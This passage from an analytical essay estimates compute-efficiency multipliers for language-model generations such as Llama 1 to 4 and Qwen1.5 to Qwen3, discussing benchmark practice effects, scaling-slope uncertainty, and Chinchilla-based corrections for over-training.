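A multiplier calculated from ordinary MMLU or GSM8K scores for models from before and after late 2023 may therefore mostly reflect practice for those tests. Comparisons between developers may have the same problem. At equal compute, Qwen 1.5 clearly outscored Llama 2 before the extra training, but the two scored similarly after it.

Underlying efficiency may still have improved, despite the experiment's result. In a separate analysis of the GSM8K results, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the part of the newer models' lead that practice can't explain as zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real lead of 6 points, almost a third of the original, would be consistent with their estimate. Their comparison at equal compute also misses gains that developers used to make models smaller. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B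 for similar training compute, even though it was heavily over-trained, which normally makes a model weaker than its compute would allow. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, reports a gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag in a comparison that starts with DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 and involves no distillation or synthetic data.

Another reply is that preparing a model for useful tasks is real progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't consider it cheating. Someone who wants a model to solve mathematics problems benefits if it has been trained on mathematics, whatever the effect on a scaling law.

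This argument justifies counting practice as progress, but it is weak support for treating practice as a compute multiplier. The multiple-choice practice used about 30 million tokens, repeated three times, while Llama 2 had trained on 2 trillion. An older model could make up the difference with less than 0.01% more training, so a multiplier implying that it needs several times more compute is misleading. The gain from practice also happens only once, but a forecaster who treats it as drift will expect it to happen again.

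The remedy is to give both generations the same fine-tuning before comparing them. The study's fine-tuning took about 10,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or around 180 per model, which is expensive for an individual but tiny compared with pretraining. Testing knowledge without lettered choices takes even less compute because it needs no extra training, and on MMLU it removed the newer models' significant lead.

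### Drift on one skill and not on another

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two come from different categories. These figures can exaggerate the agreement, because models released years apart score differently on almost any test (Epoch AI, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*). Successive generations from one developer are closer together, and their gains can be much less even across benchmarks.

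Ho and Berg found little improvement from reasoning training on a creative-writing benchmark or on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. So one change in training can raise compute efficiency 10x on mathematics and hardly at all on other tasks.

According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better on software tasks than their general index scores would suggest, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores. If so, Anthropic's models have recently improved faster on mathematics than their general scores show.

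The mathematics and software versions of the index can show such a change relative to other models, but not whether AI in general has progressed faster in mathematics than in software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation makes every version rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The choice of benchmarks can therefore greatly affect the measured drift. Suppose the invented developer Alder releases two generations with equal compute. The newer one improves from 30% to 50% on a mathematics test and stays at 60% on a knowledge test. If tenfold compute adds 1.0 to the log-odds on both tests, the compute-efficiency multiplier is 7x for mathematics and 1x for knowledge. Averaging the two log-odds gains gives 2.7x, but with three such mathematics tests and one knowledge test the average gives 4.3x. Ho and colleagues say their own set of benchmarks probably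 leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so an estimate based on their index should come with separate multipliers for the main skills.

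## Fitting each generation's curve and reading off the multiplier

Once every model has a compute figure and a score, a straight line gives the multiplier. Ho and colleagues, who built the stitched index, write the line as

S = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the scaling slope, and b is now the height of the line. The logarithm is natural, so the gain from tenfold compute is 2.3 × k.

To find the multiplier, fit this line to the older generation's models, which share one recipe. Then take a newer model's score and solve for the compute at which the old recipe would have reached it:

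ln(C_old recipe) = (S_new − b) / k

The multiplier, M, is that compute divided by the compute the newer model actually used. If the two generations' lines are parallel, M = exp((b_new − b_old) / k).

### Measuring a model in Llama 2 compute

Ruan and colleagues use this method to put many families on one scale. They take Llama 2 as the reference family and define a model's family-equivalent FLOPs as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

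For a task of interest, they choose the weights on their principal components that best predict performance, which reduces each model's scores to a single number, P. Within a family, P is also roughly a straight line in log compute:

P = w × log(C) + b

They estimate w and b from the Llama 2 models alone, then turn the equation round to find any other model's Llama 2 equivalent:

log(C_equivalent) = (P − b) / w

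Only the reference family, Llama 2, needs models of several sizes. A generation with a single model still gets a multiplier, and a closed model gets an equivalent compute even if its real compute is secret. But an error in Llama 2's slope affects every other family's result.

A simplified calculation with one benchmark shows the arithmetic. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Llama 2 7B was trained with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and scored 43.8% on MMLU, while Llama 2 70B used ten times as much compute and scored 69.8%. Corrected for guessing, those scores are −1.10 and 0.40 in log-odds, so tenfold compute adds 1.49. Llama 3 8B scored 66.5%, or 0.21 in log-odds, which is 0.18 below Llama 2 70B. To match it, the Llama 2 recipe would have needed 10^(−0.18/1.49), or about three-quarters, of the 70B model's compute, which is about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so its multiplier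 is 6.3/7.2, or about 0.9.

The raw multiplier implies that Meta's efficiency fell slightly between the two generations, even though the newer model nearly matched one almost nine times its size. Over-training, which shows up as inefficiency in the raw multiplier, explains most of this discrepancy.

### Three slopes and three rates of progress

In that example, the exact slope hardly matters because the new model's score falls between two Llama 2 scores. Ho and colleagues show that the slope matters a great deal for tracking progress over several years.

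The paper estimates the field-wide rate of algorithmic progress using slopes from families whose models share a recipe. Three families had enough data, with four models in each. For each slope, the paper calculates b for models at the frontier of capability, measures how fast b rose, and converts the rise into compute.

| Family that supplies the slope | k | Gain from tenfold compute | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
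|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |

These rates are for the field, not for Meta. The frontier models are the same in every row, so the difference between 4x and 20x a year comes entirely from the choice of slope. Using the rounded k and b published for Llama 3.1 gives 28x instead of 20x. The average slope of 0.168 gives a central estimate of about 6x a year. Following the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability raises that estimate to about 9x.

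Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure because it is far above earlier estimates. If Meta had distilled the smaller models from the largest one, the smaller models would be unusually good for their compute, which would easily explain the low slope. But as far as the researchers know, Meta did not do this, so they kept the result.

The table also shows why b has to be estimated again whenever k changes. A model's b is whatever remains of its capability after subtracting the part that the slope credits to compute:

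b = S − k × ln(C)

Newer frontier models are both better and larger. With a lower slope, the extra compute explains less of their improvement, which leaves more of it in b. Each unit of b is also worth more compute, so a lower slope raises the estimate in two ways. Keeping Llama 2's yearly rise in b of 0.26 and changing only the slope to Llama 3.1's would give exp(0.26/0.12), or about 9x a year, less than half the published rate.

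### Why four models do not fix a slope

Suppose a family has four models spaced evenly over a tenfold range of compute, with a true slope of 0.17 and scores that scatter around the line by 0.05 units. That scatter is equivalent to changing compute by a factor of only about 1.35, but a standard 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.04 to 0.30. If a new model scores 0.2 units above the old line at the same compute, the central estimate of its multiplier is 3.2x, but it could be anything from 2x to more than 80x.

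Such a line would still fit well, typically explaining about 94% of the variation in the four scores. Ruan and colleagues report similar fits, above 90%, within model families. But a high R² on four points mainly confirms that larger models do better.

A fifth model over the same range would narrow the interval from ±0.13 to ±0.09, partly because four models leave only two spare data points for estimating the scatter. Spreading the original four over a hundredfold range instead would narrow it to ±0.06. A generation's smallest models are therefore worth including, provided they score clearly above chance.

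Evidence from pretraining loss supports the same conclusion. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 models. They found that training the same model from different random starting values could change its loss by up to about 4%, and that a single outlier model could make a fit inaccurate even when they added larger models. They recommend using at least five models. Including checkpoints from partway through training also improved their fits, but few large open-weight developers release these.

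Since most generations come in fewer than five sizes, it usually makes sense to use other families to help estimate the slope. The simplest way is to fit one line through every model with a known compute figure. Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 this way, with an interval of only 0.19 to 0.24, and progress of 3.5x a year at the frontier of algorithmic quality. The narrow interval is misleading because larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the gains from better recipes are counted as gains from compute. This makes the slope too high and the progress estimate too low.

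A better way is to give all generations the same slope but separate heights, so that the slope comes from comparing models within each generation. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) does this for 30 families and treats each family's height as its efficiency. It argues that separate slopes are hard or even impossible to estimate from so few models per family. With a shared slope, a single model is enough to estimate a new family's height.

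*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also uses a shared slope, but treats the heights as random draws from a bell curve. This steadies the estimates for families with few models, but it assumes that a family's height is unrelated to the size of its models. If newer families are better and also have larger models, some of the improvement can end up in the slope estimate, as it does when a single line is fitted to all models, so separate fixed heights are safer for measuring drift.

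Sharing a slope assumes that recipes change the line's height but not its steepness. Choshen and colleagues found that the constants in their scaling laws often differed dramatically between model families, but that borrowing some of them could still work well. With a borrowed constant for model size, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints to within 1%. For OPT, an older family, their prediction for a 175-billion-parameter model, based on models of up to 8.7 billion, was off by 37%.

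Another option is to avoid slopes and look for models that reached the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues tried this within narrow bands of capability and found yearly reductions ranging from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. The estimates depend heavily on individual models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a reduction of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

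### When the slopes differ

If a new recipe does change the slope, there is no single multiplier. The lines move apart or together as compute grows, and the multiplier changes with them:

M(C) = M(C₀) × (C / C₀)^(k_new/k_old − 1)

Here C is the compute of the newer model and C₀ is any level at which the multiplier is known. If the old slope is 0.16, the new slope is 0.20 and the multiplier is 2x at 10²³ FLOP, then the multiplier is 3.6x at 10²⁴ and 6.3x at 10²⁵. An innovation that works better at larger scale would produce this pattern, though Ho and colleagues had too few models to test for such an innovation.

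Comparing the two values of b directly is meaningless when the slopes differ, because b is the line's height at 1 FLOP, some 24 powers of ten below the compute of the models in question. For a line through the same point at 10²⁴ FLOP, changing k from 0.20 to 0.12 moves b by 4.4 units, while the entire gap between Claude 2 and GPT-5 on this scale is 1.25 units. Using ln(C / 10²⁴) in place of ln(C) avoids the problem, because b then becomes the capability at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the comparison is meaningful.

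The slope may really have changed with Llama 3. Its 70B model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 79.2% on MMLU. Between the 8B and 70B models, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.79 to the log-odds, about half as much as in Llama 2. The multiplier relative to Llama 2 therefore falls from 0.9 at the 8B model's compute to 0.3 at the 70B model's. Ho and colleagues also found a low slope for Llama 3.1, using a broader set of tests.

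The recipe may not be why the slopes appear to differ. Faulty questions can cap benchmark scores below 100%, which would lower the best models' scores most, and the multiplier for the 70B model comes from extending Llama 2's line well beyond the largest Llama 2 model. In such cases, it is best to report the multiplier at two levels of compute, one where both generations have models and it can be measured, and one near the next model's compute, where it is partly a guess about how the old recipe would perform.

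### Correcting for over-training

Meta used similar amounts of compute to train Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B but divided it very differently between model size and data. It trained the first on 2 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, and the second on 15 trillion, or 1,875 per parameter. The smaller model takes much less compute to run, but a larger model trained on less data would have performed better for the same training compute.

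The usual way to estimate the cost of this choice is the Chinchilla formula, which a DeepMind team published in 2022 after training more than 400 models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

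In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 245 of the training runs from a published figure. They excluded five outliers, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind's constants fitted the data less well because the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed.

To find the least compute that reaches a given loss, one minimises 6ND while holding L fixed. Adding 1% to the parameters costs as much compute as adding 1% to the tokens, so at the best balance the two must reduce the loss equally:

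α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Writing R for L − E, the part of the loss that more compute could remove, this gives

N* = ((α + β) × A / (β × R))^(1/α)

D* = ((α + β) × B / (α × R))^(1/β)

and the least compute is 6 × N* × D*. Dividing the actual compute by this figure gives the over-training penalty.

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss due to limited size | 0.081 | 0.173 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.066 | 0.032 |
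| Predicted loss | 1.965 | 2.022 |
| Best-balanced model with the same loss | 87B on 1.6 trillion tokens | 34B on 0.64 trillion tokens |
| Actual compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Least compute (FLOP) | 8.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Penalty | 1.02x | 5.5x |

Llama 2 70B had an almost perfect balance between model size and training data. Llama 3 8B used 5.5 times the compute needed to reach its predicted loss. The calculation takes only the trade-off between size and data from DeepMind's models, and assumes that it also holds for Meta's. The predicted losses differ from the ones Meta measured because Meta used different data and a different tokenizer.

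A quick correction is to multiply the raw multiplier by the ratio of the penalties, which turns 0.9x on MMLU into 4.8x. But Llama 2 7B was also over-trained, with a penalty of 1.9x, so part of the raw Llama 2 slope reflects the larger model's better balance. A more careful method replaces every model's compute with its least compute before fitting the line. This lowers the Llama 2 slope on MMLU from 1.49 to 1.18 and gives a corrected multiplier of 4.4x.

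The same calculation gives quite different results on HellaSwag and on HumanEval, a programming test.

| Benchmark | Raw multiplier, Llama 2 to Llama 3 8B | Corrected multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3x | 1.1x |
| MMLU | 0.9x | 4.4x |
| HumanEval | 2.7x | 18x |

The uncorrected results were a mix of losses and gains, but the corrected results show no clear loss. The correction doesn't bring the benchmarks any closer to agreement, and the MMLU figure may still include the effects of training for the test.

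### How far to trust the penalty

With DeepMind's original constants, the penalties are 1.05x and 2.5x, and the corrected multiplier on MMLU is 2.0x instead of 4.4x. The refitted constants deserve more weight because they put the best balance at around 20 tokens per parameter, which matches both DeepMind's other two methods and the way it trained Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70. A later reconstruction, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), closely matches Besiroglu and colleagues' results on how the best model size grows with compute and on the uncertainty. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

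All these checks concern the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, but the penalty for Llama 3 8B depends on how quickly the returns to extra data diminish at almost 100 times that ratio. DeepMind's runs used at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Llama 3 8B was trained on. *Skaling* (2026) tested the formula beyond the range of the data used to fit it. On one large set of training runs, the formula's error was about 2.6 times as large when predicting results for more tokens as it was within that range. On DeepMind's own runs, the error did not grow.

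Small errors in loss matter because only a small part of the loss is reducible. For Llama 3 8B, a 1% error in the predicted loss changes the minimum compute needed to reach that loss by a factor of about 1.7. Data quality adds to the uncertainty, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data lowers the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. If so, the penalty for Llama 3 8B could be larger than 5.5x.

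The correction can also be tested on Llama 3 70B, which was trained on 214 tokens per parameter and so has a penalty of 1.7x. If the correction worked well and both sizes had the same recipe, it should bring the 8B and 70B multipliers closer together. Instead, it widens the gap on MMLU, from 0.9x for the 8B model and 0.3x for the 70B to 4.4x and 0.7x. The gap also widens on HellaSwag and HumanEval. Benchmark ceilings may be partly responsible, but the formula may also exaggerate the 8B model's penalty. It is reasonable to put that penalty somewhere between 2x and 6x, with the corrected multiplier uncertain by at least as much.

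One can avoid DeepMind's constants by estimating the trade-off from benchmark scores. Maia Polo and colleagues enter parameters and tokens separately, together with a term that lets the value of one depend on the other. A family's height then measures its efficiency after allowing for how it divided its compute. Leaving out the joint term, and assuming that a developer would increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, the multiplier is

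M = exp(2 × (height_new − height_old) / (slope_parameters + slope_tokens))

Fitting each generation's curve requires families with different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every model in a family was trained on the same number of tokens, as in Llama 2, we can't estimate the effect of more data from that family alone.

### Choosing between the raw and corrected multipliers

The raw multiplier is the right one for measuring what a given amount of training compute produced. A regulator with a threshold in FLOP needs it, because the threshold applies to the compute a developer used, not the compute it could have used. It is also right for forecasting a model with about the same balance of parameters and training tokens as the last one, such as another 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

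The corrected multiplier is better for judging whether the developer's methods and data have improved, because it doesn't count over-training as a decline in research. Over-training is a commercial choice, and often a sensible one. Compared with the best-balanced 34B model in the table, Llama 3 8B took an extra 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train but saves about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it processes. The savings match the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, a modest amount for a widely used model.

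If two generations have the same penalty, the correction cancels and the raw multiplier works for both questions. If the next model will have a different balance, the forecaster should divide its planned compute by its penalty, then apply the corrected multiplier. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a penalty of 2x counts as 5 × 10²⁴ before any gain from the recipe. Forecasting a well-balanced successor with Llama 3 8B's raw multiplier would understate the successor's effective compute about fivefold. If the successor were another heavily over-trained small model, using the corrected multiplier would overstate it by about as much.

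## What the Llama and Qwen generations show

Meta and Alibaba have published sizes, training tokens and base-model scores for several successive generations, so calculating multipliers for Llama and Qwen takes little guesswork about compute. But the results are hard to interpret, because a single generation step can look like a small loss or a fiftyfold gain, depending on the benchmark, the model chosen to represent the generation, and whether the compute count includes a larger teacher model.

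### Llama from 1 to 3.1

The figures for Llama 1 come from *From Words to Watts* (2023), and those for Llama 3.1 405B come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The figures for Llama 4 come from Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces along with scores for Llama 3.1. Alibaba tested the two Llama 3 models for its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
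|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | Feb 2023 | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | about 65 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6 | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.5 | 52.8 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.3 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85.2 | 61.6 | 53.5 |
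| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17B active of 109B | 40T | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 79.6 | 58.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17B active of 400B | 22T | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 85.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 |

Chip time gives a rough check on the compute column. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 2,048 Nvidia A100s running for 504 hours for Llama 1 65B, 1.7 million A100-hours for Llama 2 70B and 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. These imply utilisation of 47%, 44% and 35%. Maverick's 2.38 million H100-hours and Scout's 5 million imply 26% and 23%, which is low but plausible for mixture-of-experts models. None of the final runs seems to be missing much compute. Meta's later paper gives Llama 2's training data as 1.8 trillion tokens, which would lower its compute by 10%.

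*Llama 2* (2023) reports that the 70B model beat Llama 1 65B by about 5 points on MMLU and 8 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). At Llama 2's slope, a 5-point gain on MMLU takes about 1.5 times as much compute, which is roughly the increase Meta made. The multiplier is therefore 1.0x, meaning the extra compute explains the whole MMLU gain. With Llama 3's flatter slope, the multiplier is 1.4x. The larger gain on BBH suggests that reasoning may have improved more than knowledge.

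From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the multipliers on MMLU were 0.9x for the 8B model and 0.3x for the 70B model, or 4.4x and 0.7x after correcting for over-training. The multiplier for Llama 3.1 405B was lower still, at 0.1x. That model used 45 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, but the Llama 2 line implies that 4.8 times as much would have been enough to reach its MMLU score.

That figure reflects the limits of MMLU more than Meta's efficiency. Multiplying compute by ten adds 1.49 to the log-odds within Llama 2, 0.79 between the two Llama 3 models, and only 0.56 between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. The gain shrinks in much the same way within Qwen2.5, where every model was trained on the same number of tokens, from 1.3 between the 3B and 7B models to 0.6 between the 32B and 72B. A new recipe can't explain a decline within one generation, so the test's ceiling probably explains much of the apparent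 decline in Llama as well.

The step from Llama 3 to 3.1 is mainly useful for measuring noise. The two 70B models are the same size and were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, and Meta calls both generations Llama 3 in its paper. If the recipe barely changed, the multiplier should be close to 1. Comparing Alibaba's scores for the older model with Meta's for the newer one gives 0.9x on MMLU, 1.3x on MMLU-Pro, 0.9x on MATH and 0.4x on MBPP, a programming test. The MBPP result probably reflects a difference in how the two companies ran the test. So a multiplier between roughly 0.8x and 1.3x on a single benchmark is hard to distinguish from no change, and even a twofold change may not be real when different companies ran the tests.

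### Llama 4 and its teacher

Llama 4 Maverick scored about the same as Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and slightly higher on MMLU-Pro. It used 17 times less compute, or 13 times less measured in H100-hours. Alibaba, a rival of Meta, later ran its own tests on both Llama 4 base models for the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and its scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH are all within about 2 points of Meta's.

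The 7.38 million GPU-hours on the model card cover only Scout and Maverick, and exclude the compute used to train their teacher model. According to *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance*, Meta distilled both from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that it had not released. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists Behemoth at 288 billion active parameters.

Meta hasn't disclosed how it did the distillation, but a hypothetical case shows how much it could matter. Suppose Behemoth trained on 22 trillion tokens, as Maverick did, and then generated predictions for all of Maverick's training data. Training Behemoth would have taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, coincidentally the same as Llama 3.1 405B, and generating the predictions would have taken another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares the two Llama 4 models with a line through Llama 3.1 70B and 405B.

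| Benchmark | Scout, final run | Maverick, final run | Maverick with teacher's outputs | Maverick with teacher's training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.7x | 19x | 2.8x | 0.8x |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.2x | 23x | 3.5x | 1.0x |
| MATH | 5.8x | 55x | 8.3x | 2.3x |
| MBPP | 2.1x | 38x | 5.8x | 1.6x |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 3.0x | 6x | 0.9x | 0.3x |

Maverick is about as efficient as Llama 3.1 405B when all the compute for its teacher, Behemoth, is included. This is the least favorable way to count for Maverick, since Behemoth also taught Scout and Meta could have used it for other models. Meta may also have collected Behemoth's predictions while training it, which would have taken little extra compute. Even so, the 19x figure on MMLU is a poor guide to how efficient the next Behemoth will be.

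Scout belongs to the same generation as Maverick and has the same number of active parameters, and Meta trained it on almost twice as much data. Yet it did worse than Maverick on all five tests, and its multipliers are 2 to 18 times lower. The obvious difference is total size, since Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion. It is correct to calculate compute from active parameters, but a model with more experts can store more, which raises its score with little extra training compute. When a developer moves to a mixture of experts, its multiplier therefore depends heavily on how many inactive parameters it adds. Two models aren't enough to separate that choice from other improvements in the recipe.

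### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta reports a compute efficiency gain of more than 10x over Maverick for its next model, Muse Spark, based on a scaling law fitted to small models. In principle, this method is better than comparing two finished models, because the company can train the small models with one recipe, choose their sizes and use the same test throughout. Meta attributes the gain to changes in architecture, optimisation and data curation, and reports that the new recipe is also significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare. But it gives no error range and doesn't name the performance measure. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because Meta has kept Muse Spark's weights closed and, as *Life After Llama* notes, has not disclosed its parameter count or training data.

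The meaning of the tenfold figure could change depending on whether Maverick's compute includes any of Behemoth's and whether the comparison adjusts for Maverick's over-training. Maverick trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. By the Chinchilla formula, it used roughly four times the compute that a well-balanced model would need for the same performance. The formula comes from dense models, in which every parameter processes every token, so it may overstate the excess for a mixture of experts. If Meta compared well-balanced new models with Maverick's actual compute, some of the tenfold gain would come simply from training larger models on fewer tokens.

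Multiplying the last two steps gives a surprising total of 190x in 21 months, or 20x a year, if Maverick is 19 times as efficient as Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and Muse Spark's recipe is 10 times as efficient as Maverick's. Omitting Behemoth's compute from both steps doesn't distort this total, because Maverick's compute cancels. The total could still be too high if Muse Spark had an uncounted teacher of its own, or if its recipe's advantage in small models shrinks at full size.

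| Step | Months | Multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | 5 | 1.0x (0.9x to 1.4x) | 1.0x (0.9x to 2.2x) |
| Llama 2 to 3, raw | 9 | 0.3x to 0.9x | 0.2x to 0.9x |
| Llama 2 to 3, corrected for over-training | 9 | 0.7x to 4.4x | 0.6x to 7x |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 3 | about 1x (0.4x to 1.3x) | too short to convert |
| Llama 3.1 to 4 Scout | 9 | 1.7x to 5.8x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 to 4 Maverick, final run | 9 | 6x to 55x | 11x to 210x |
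| Llama 3.1 to 4 Maverick, with teacher's outputs | 9 | 0.9x to 8.3x | 0.9x to 17x |
| Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark | 12 | more than 10x | more than 10x |

The ranges for Llama 2 to 3 come from the two model sizes on MMLU, and those for Llama 4 come from the five benchmarks. Both sets of ranges leave out most of the uncertainty in the slopes, so the true ranges are wider.

Llama's drift was uneven on all of these counts. Raw efficiency on MMLU was flat or falling through July 2024, while Meta spent its extra compute on larger models and on small models that are cheap to run. The large gains came afterwards, when Meta changed the architecture, used a teacher model and then rebuilt its pretraining. A forecast of the fourth step based on the first three would have greatly underestimated Maverick. The size of that jump also depends on the benchmark. The gain from Llama 3.1 to Maverick is about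 three times as large on MATH as on MMLU, and Maverick scored lower than the 405B model in the multilingual test.

### Qwen3 against Qwen2.5 models twice its size

Alibaba's reports are better suited to this kind of work because each one tests the new base models and the previous generation together. The scores also agree well between reports. For example, Qwen2-72B scores 84.2% on MMLU in both reports that include it, and its MATH scores differ by only 0.2 points. The Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 figures below come from *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), and the sizes are the rounded figures in the models' names.

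| Model | Release | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Feb 2024 | 3T | 1.3 × 10²³ | 61.0 | 29.9 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Feb 2024 | 3T | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 77.5 | 45.8 | 65.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | June 2024 | 7T | 2.9 × 10²³ | 70.3 | 40.0 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 7T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 84.2 | 55.6 | 82.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sept 2024 | 18T | 7.6 × 10²³ | 74.2 | 45.0 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
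| Qwen2.5-14B | Sept 2024 | 18T | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 79.7 | 51.2 | 78.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sept 2024 | 18T | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 83.3 | 55.1 | 84.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | 18T | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 86.1 | 58.1 | 86.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 36T | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 76.9 | 56.7 | 78.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 36T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 81.1 | 61.0 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 36T | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 83.6 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 61.6 |

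The *Qwen3 Technical Report* claims that Qwen3 base models perform comparably to Qwen2.5 models about twice their size. Qwen3-32B, for instance, beats Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of 15 benchmarks. But Alibaba also doubled the training data, from 18 to 36 trillion tokens. A model half the size trained on twice the data takes the same compute, so the claim implies almost no gain in performance per FLOP.

| Qwen3 model | Comparable Qwen2.5 model | Raw multiplier | Over-training penalty, old and new | Corrected multiplier |
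|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3B | 0.9x | 12x and 34x | 2.4x |
| 4B | 7B | 0.9x | 6.8x and 17x | 2.2x |
| 8B | 14B | 0.9x | 4.4x and 10x | 2.1x |
| 14B | 32B | 1.1x | 2.7x and 7.0x | 2.9x |
| 32B | 72B | 1.1x | 1.8x and 4.1x | 2.5x |

Over seven months, the raw multipliers work out to 0.8x to 1.3x a year, and the corrected ones to 3.5x to 6.4x. Alibaba got no more capability from each FLOP, but it produced a model half the size, which takes half the compute to run. The corrected multipliers are higher because they include that reduction.

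The corrected figures look consistent, but they all depend on the same formula. The 1.7B model trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times the usual optimum and far outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. With DeepMind's original constants, the corrected multiplier for the 32B model falls from 2.5x to 1.8x. The formula may also overstate the value of the extra data, unless the data's quality improved too. Before training the larger Qwen2 models, Alibaba loosened its quality filter to get 12 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion, but Yang and colleagues report that the model trained on the larger dataset wasn't significantly better.

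The raw figures also omit the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to generate "trillions of text tokens" for Qwen3's training data. If a 72-billion-parameter model generated 2 trillion of them, that took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Including this would add 4% to the compute of Qwen3-32B but almost 80% to that of Qwen3-1.7B, which would lower the small model's raw multiplier from 0.9x to about 0.5x. Comparing base models avoids a larger problem with the chat models, because Alibaba distilled the smaller Qwen3 chat models from the larger ones during post-training.

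### The benchmarks behind the claim

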